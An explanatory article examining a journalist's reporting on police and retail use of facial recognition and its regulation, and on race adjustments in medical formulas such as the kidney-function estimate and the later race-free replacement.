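Amazon's investors voted in Seattle to reject two proposals to limit sales of its facial recognition software to governments, as most people had expected. Privacy groups took comfort that the proposals had reached the ballot at all, after Amazon complained about them to the financial regulator. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), called the vote "an embarrassment for Amazon's leadership".

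The ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default 80% confidence threshold, when police should use 99%. Amazon's point about accuracy is fair, but a police department could just as easily have left the default in place.

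In Washington, a House committee heard from critics of the technology. Mark Meadows, a conservative Republican, told the committee, "You've now hit the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together." The story described this as a sign that Congress might act even if companies didn't. Instead, Amazon suspended police use of its software in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and Congress has never passed a general limit on the technology.

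The story attributed the pressure for limits to concerns about "accuracy and fairness", which understates how much the politicians worried about surveillance. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), opens with two of them talking mostly about being watched. Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman, described how Baltimore police used the software to find and arrest people protesting the death of Freddie Gray. He had walked the streets with residents and thought police had probably scanned him. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, compared live scanning to Orwell's *1984*. This shared worry explains their alliance better than accuracy does, since people at a gun-rights rally have as much reason to fear identification as people at a march against the police.

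### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

Making facial recognition more accurate addresses the objection about wrongful arrests but strengthens the objection about surveillance. If the police filmed a march of 10,000 people and used software that failed on a third of the faces, they would get a list with missing and wrong names. With perfect software, they would know the name of everyone who had marched.

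An Atlantic story from 2016 had set out both objections. The surviving copy, Nextgov's *Half of American Adults Are in Police Facial-Recognition Databases* (2016), also has no byline, so Waddell's authorship is uncertain. It describes a year-long investigation at Georgetown University, whose researchers filed more than 100 records requests about police use of the technology. They estimated that searches covered more than 117 million American adults, largely because police could search driving-licence photographs. About 80% of the photographs in the FBI's network showed people who weren't criminals. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had uploaded every driving licence and mugshot from Honduras.

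The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law distinguished between using facial recognition to identify someone police have lawfully stopped and using it to continuously scan everyone who walks past a camera. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, proposed rules along similar lines at the 2019 hearing. He wanted Congress to ban scanning without suspicion for ordinary police work, and to let officers search for a particular suspect only with probable cause and a sworn statement. He argued that courts would move too slowly to set these limits.

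No officer can put names to thousands of strangers, so it would be a weak defense of live scanning for police to say that officers have always been free to watch a crowd. They could better defend it by saying that it catches people. London's Metropolitan Police reports 100 arrests using live scanning with mounted cameras, including that of a kidnapping suspect, and a ban like Ferguson's would prevent arrests of that kind. Error rates can't settle whether a ban is worth that loss, which depends on how much one minds the police being able to identify everybody.

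### The city bans

In his December newsletter, Waddell listed San Francisco, Oakland, and the Massachusetts communities of Somerville and Brookline as places that had banned facial recognition. He didn't explain that the bans apply to local government, including the police, but not to shops, landlords or federal agencies.

The gap in the law for shops is serious. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Its staff followed and confronted customers over false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) eventually barred the company from using it in its shops for five years, under ordinary consumer protection law. Portland, Oregon, is unusual in banning private use of the technology in public places.

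San Francisco and Boston still have bans. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 but loosened the ban in 2022 to allow searches over violent crimes. The Washington Post (2025) then revealed that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network. A year earlier, the paper had reported that San Francisco officers got around their city's ban by asking outside agencies to run searches for them.

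Some states limit police use of facial recognition instead of banning it. Maryland allows searches only for certain serious crimes and makes prosecutors tell the defence about the searches, and Montana and Utah require a warrant. These rules apply to every police force in the state, so officers can't avoid them by asking police in the next town to run a search. Unlike an accuracy standard, they also address part of the objection to surveillance.

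### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Six weeks before the House hearing, Democrats had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill with a much wider scope. It would have covered companies with annual revenue above $50 million, companies holding data on more than a million people, and data brokers. It would have given the FTC two years to write the detailed rules, according to Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

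These companies would have had to assess their "high-risk" systems, which included automated decision systems that might contribute to inaccuracy, bias or discrimination, and systems that monitor a large public place. According to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), each assessment of a decision system would have had to describe the system in detail, weigh its costs and benefits, identify the risks to personal information and explain how the company was reducing them. Rite Aid's cameras would probably have qualified, but a police department's would not have, because the FTC regulates businesses.

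The bill would have addressed part of Waddell's complaint from January 2019 that AI had no fixed rules. If the warehouse company was big enough, it would have had to examine its hiring software and might well have found the postcode rule. But the bill let companies decide whether to publish their assessments, so the rejected southerners might never have heard about the rule.

Waddell doesn't seem to have covered the bill. Neither "Facial recognition under fire," which discusses what Congress might do, nor his December newsletter on biased AI mentions it. The House version had 31 cosponsors, all Democrats, and saw no major action after April 11, 2019, the day after its introduction, according to ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). The Senate version died in committee. Supporters have reintroduced revised versions since, but Congress hasn't passed one.

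States have gone further, mostly on employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when AI is used in decisions such as hiring, and has banned uses that discriminate. California's civil rights rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025, and the state's privacy rules give companies until January 2027 to comply with requirements on automated decisions. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it. Waddell said in 2019 that people usually don't know when software played a part in a decision, but job applicants in Illinois should now at least be told.

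## What did his investigation of race in medical formulas find?

A long feature in Consumer Reports in September 2020 reported that race adjustments in medical formulas usually made Black patients look healthier than other people with the same test results, which could delay their treatment. Kidney patients could often see the effect of the adjustment, because laboratories printed the adjusted figure beside the unadjusted one. A surviving copy of the feature has no byline, but Waddell very probably wrote it, since he signed the magazine's follow-up in March 2021.

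### From a blood test to the transplant list

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres a minute for a body of standard size. A normal GFR is roughly 60 or above. An American patient needs a GFR of 20 or below to join the waiting list for a kidney from a dead donor. When the feature appeared, more than 92,000 people were on the list, and surgeons had carried out about 23,400 transplants the year before.

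Measuring GFR directly usually means infusing a tracer into the patient and taking carefully timed samples of blood and urine. Doctors mostly estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A high level suggests failing kidneys, but it can also mean that someone is muscular or eats a lot of protein. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, give the formula behind many of the tests:

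GFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

For a 55-year-old man, a creatinine level of about 3.24 milligrams per decilitre gives a GFR of 20, which qualifies him for the list. If the laboratory records him as Black, the same creatinine level gives a GFR of 24, and he doesn't qualify until his creatinine rises another 18%, to about 3.82.

Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, got back a report for a patient the feature calls Eli. It listed his GFR as 20 "if not African American" and 24 "if African American". She doubted that being Black gave him better kidneys, so she ordered a 24-hour urine collection test, which has no race adjustment. The result was 20, and Eli joined the transplant list.

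Eli had been muscular, but he had lost much of his bulk by then. The usual justification for the adjustment was that Black people have more muscle, so the formula adjusted for extra muscle while he was losing it. His kidneys may even have been worse than the second test suggested, because Grubbs seems to have ordered a creatinine clearance test, which overstated the true filtration rate by 19% on average in the study behind the formula. A critic of the adjustment chose this case, but it shows how much can depend on whether a doctor orders a second test.

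### What the 1999 study could support

The adjustment goes back to *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (Levey, Bosch and colleagues, 1999). The researchers used data on 1,628 people with chronic kidney disease in a trial of diet and blood pressure control. The trial had measured each person's GFR with a tracer, so the researchers could look for the combination of blood results and personal details that best predicted it. They fitted a formula to 1,070 patients and checked it on the other 558. Andrew Levey later told WHYY, for *How a clinical tool meant to predict kidney function*, that age, sex and race made the biggest difference to creatinine among people with the same GFR.

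The study included 197 Black and 1,304 white participants. The other 127 were Hispanic, Asian or "other", and the researchers counted them as white. Staff decided each participant's group, apparently by looking at their skin.

A sample of 197 is large enough to detect an average difference, and the difference it showed was very unlikely to be due to chance. A larger study in 2009 found a smaller difference, with Black participants' measured GFR 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. So the gap was probably real among the Americans in these studies.

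Neither study could explain it. Levey and colleagues suggested muscle mass, citing earlier research. According to Mohottige and colleagues, that research relied on poorly chosen samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. Diet is another possibility. The 1999 study also included few people with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and only 34 people with an estimated GFR above 90.

Applying the number to every Black patient was a much bigger step. Adjusted formulas did badly in South Africa and Ghana, and they substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. We wouldn't expect that if the gap came from a trait all Black people share. The formula also has no setting for a patient with one Black parent and one white parent, so somebody had to choose whether to apply the adjustment.

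### Thirteen formulas

Besides kidney testing, the feature includes two examples from a review of race adjustments in 13 formulas from across medicine, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2020.

One formula is a calculator for pregnant women who have had a caesarean section. It made a vaginal birth look riskier for Black and Hispanic women, so a doctor might steer them towards another caesarean, which is generally more dangerous. The other is a score used in emergency rooms for patients with abdominal pain. It rated kidney stones as less likely in Black patients, who were therefore less likely to be tested for them.

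The feature says the review didn't measure how using race in these formulas affected patients' health, which is a serious limit. The kidney stone formula alone doesn't show whether Black patients with abdominal pain are less likely to have stones. If they are, the score spares some of them an unnecessary scan. If they aren't, it leaves some in pain without a diagnosis.

The feature also traces lung tests to Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician who argued before the Civil War that Black people's smaller lung capacity made them unfit for freedom. A 1974 formula that included a race difference in lung capacity may have been the first clinical formula with a race term. But David Jones, a Harvard professor and co-author of the review, told Durham in *Is the patient Black?* that most of the tools date from the 1990s, after the National Institutes of Health began requiring the studies it funded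 to report data on race. He thinks many of their makers were trying to do right by Black patients but didn't check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

### The case for and against the adjustment

Dorothy Roberts, who teaches law and sociology at the University of Pennsylvania, told Consumer Reports that the adjustment promotes the idea that Black people are biologically distinct simply because of their race. Her objection would apply even if the formula were accurate. Nwamaka Eneanya, a kidney specialist at the same university, said a relative of hers went years without a referral for a transplant evaluation because his adjusted GFR was above 20. He got on the transplant list after she persuaded him to change doctors.

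Neil Powe, who worked at the same hospital as Grubbs, thought the adjustment made the estimates more accurate for Black patients. He warned that without it, their kidneys might look worse than they were, and doctors might diagnose kidney disease in people who didn't have it and give them too little pain medicine or chemotherapy. Those patients could also lose access to clinical trials and pay more for life insurance. The magazine added the point about doses after publication. Critics of the adjustment worried that it could make doses too high, since a patient whose kidneys look too healthy may get more of a drug than they can clear.

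Lesley Inker, the developer on the other side of the dispute, called the adjusted result "the best guess I've got" for people with Black ancestry. She said it was only a first test and that doctors should do more when the stakes are high, which is sensible advice but protects only patients whose doctors follow it.

Most of this dispute is about facts, and researchers have since tested several of them. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared formulas on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured, about 14% of them Black. These are the median errors, in GFR points:

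| Formula | Black participants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with the race adjustment | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the adjustment dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The first row shows that the adjustment overshot, which supports the critics. But dropping it, as several hospitals did in 2020, produced an error nearly twice as large in the opposite direction (second row), which supports Powe.

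The results differ for people whose kidneys are close to failing. Zelnick and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. The adjusted estimates were 3.1 points too high on average, and the unadjusted ones were only 1.7 points too low. Without the adjustment, Black patients in the study would have reached the transplant threshold 1.9 years sooner.

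So Grubbs and Powe could both be right. She was worried about patients with scores near 20, where the adjustment did more harm than good, while his worry about overdiagnosis mostly concerned people near 60. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that dropping the adjustment would have put about 981,000 more Black adults in the range for kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Some of them would have had a disease that the old formula missed, and others would have been wrongly flagged.

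### The new formula

Hospitals had begun to change their practice before the feature came out. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston stopped citing race in its reports in 2017. At the University of Washington, medical student Naomi Nkinsi challenged the adjustment in a lecture in 2018, students and faculty took up the question, and the university dropped it on June 1, 2020. The *New England Journal* review appeared that month and, according to Robeznieks, writing for the American Medical Association, led the chairman of a House committee to ask medical societies what they were doing about the misuse of race in such formulas. The two main American kidney organisations announced a joint task force at the end of August, about three weeks before the feature appeared. Many patients may have learned of the adjustment from the article, but there is no evidence that it caused the later changes.

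The task force included Eneanya and Inker, and Powe was one of its two chairs. In March 2021 the organisations said that race should not be in the formulas, and Waddell reported this in a signed follow-up. He also reported that the University of Washington's head of nephrology considered deleting the adjustment a stopgap, and that better tests might be slower and more expensive.

After weighing 26 approaches, the task force recommended the refitted 2021 formula for immediate use, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). It also wanted doctors to confirm results more often with cystatin C, a protein in the blood that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker, Eneanya, Powe and Levey co-wrote the paper that introduced the new formula. Powe told Karen Titus of the magazine CAP Today that change had been needed, "but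 we needed a pathway to replacement."

The table shows the compromise they reached. Creatinine still differs between the groups on average, and a formula without race can't account for that. The new formula splits the error between the groups, estimating GFR slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for everyone else. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that it is projected to remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults. He argues that the old formula gave people with the same measured GFR the same treatment recommendations, whatever their race. The first row of the table suggests that this was only roughly true, but his concern about missed disease is reasonable. Adding cystatin C addresses that concern better than bringing race back would, because it makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the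 gap between the groups.

Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* projects that, with the new test, about 222,000 Black adults may need lower doses of some medicines or have to avoid them, while 1.47 million other adults may no longer need an adjusted dose. Powe had predicted the effect on Black adults, but it is harmful only where the new estimate of kidney function is less accurate than the old one.

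In Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*, researchers report that switching to the new formula did not change how often doctors at Stanford's hospitals and clinics referred Black patients to kidney specialists. A doctor still has to act on the formula's result, and the patient needs a specialist with time to see them.

### Giving back the waiting time

The national transplant network banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function in July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to review their waiting lists for Black patients whose estimates would have fallen to 20 earlier without the adjustment. Hospitals had to add the lost time to those patients' waits, which count towards priority for a kidney.

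According to figures the network gave the Associated Press, by mid-March 2024 hospitals had credited more than 14,300 Black patients with an average of two years of extra waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Durham reports on two Philadelphia hospitals that adjusted the waiting times of 405 patients, 122 of whom had transplants sooner as a result. One doctor there said these patients would have got kidneys anyway, but perhaps a year or two later.

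Jazmin Evans, a doctoral student in Philadelphia, had been on dialysis for four years when she received a letter in March 2023 about the change. The correction brought her total waiting time to about eight years, and she had her transplant that July. Another patient, Craig Merritt, got a kidney three days after a hospital told him his credited time had doubled.

The policy corrected the order of the queue but didn't increase the supply of kidneys, so some other patients had to wait longer. No database records how many Black patients died because of the race adjustment, either while waiting or before they could join the list.

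### The tools that remain

A race-free version of the childbirth calculator has been available since 2021, but lung testing has been slower to change. The usual adjustment lowers the lung capacity doctors expect of a Black patient by 10% to 15%. If a healthy white man of a certain age and height is expected to have a capacity of 5 litres, a white patient who manages 3.8 litres is at 76%, which many doctors would consider low. With a 12% adjustment, a Black patient of the same age and height is expected to manage only 4.4 litres, so the same 3.8 litres is 86% and looks normal. He may then go undiagnosed or find it harder to get on the list for a lung transplant.

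In 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided against using race to interpret these tests, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. The society now endorses a race-free formula, but hospitals don't have to adopt it. In a June 2026 broadcast, *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients*, Alabama Public Radio was still asking why doctors use adjusted tests.

Durham counted 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five devices, five laboratory tests and one treatment recommendation that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. This count slightly overstates the number of race adjustments. Its categories match those of a database listed in the Doris Duke Foundation's *Resources for Journalists*. That database includes devices because they work better on some groups than on others, even if nobody designed them to take race into account.

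Researchers can compile a list like this because anyone can see the race term in the formulas. A reporter told the Association of Health Care Journalists for *How I Did It* (2024) that the kidney test drew so much attention partly because the adjustment also appears on laboratory reports. Once critics had found the number 1.212, they could ask where it came from, work out which patients it delayed and recalculate old results without it. Nobody could do that with the program that used cost as a proxy for medical need, because it had no race term to remove.
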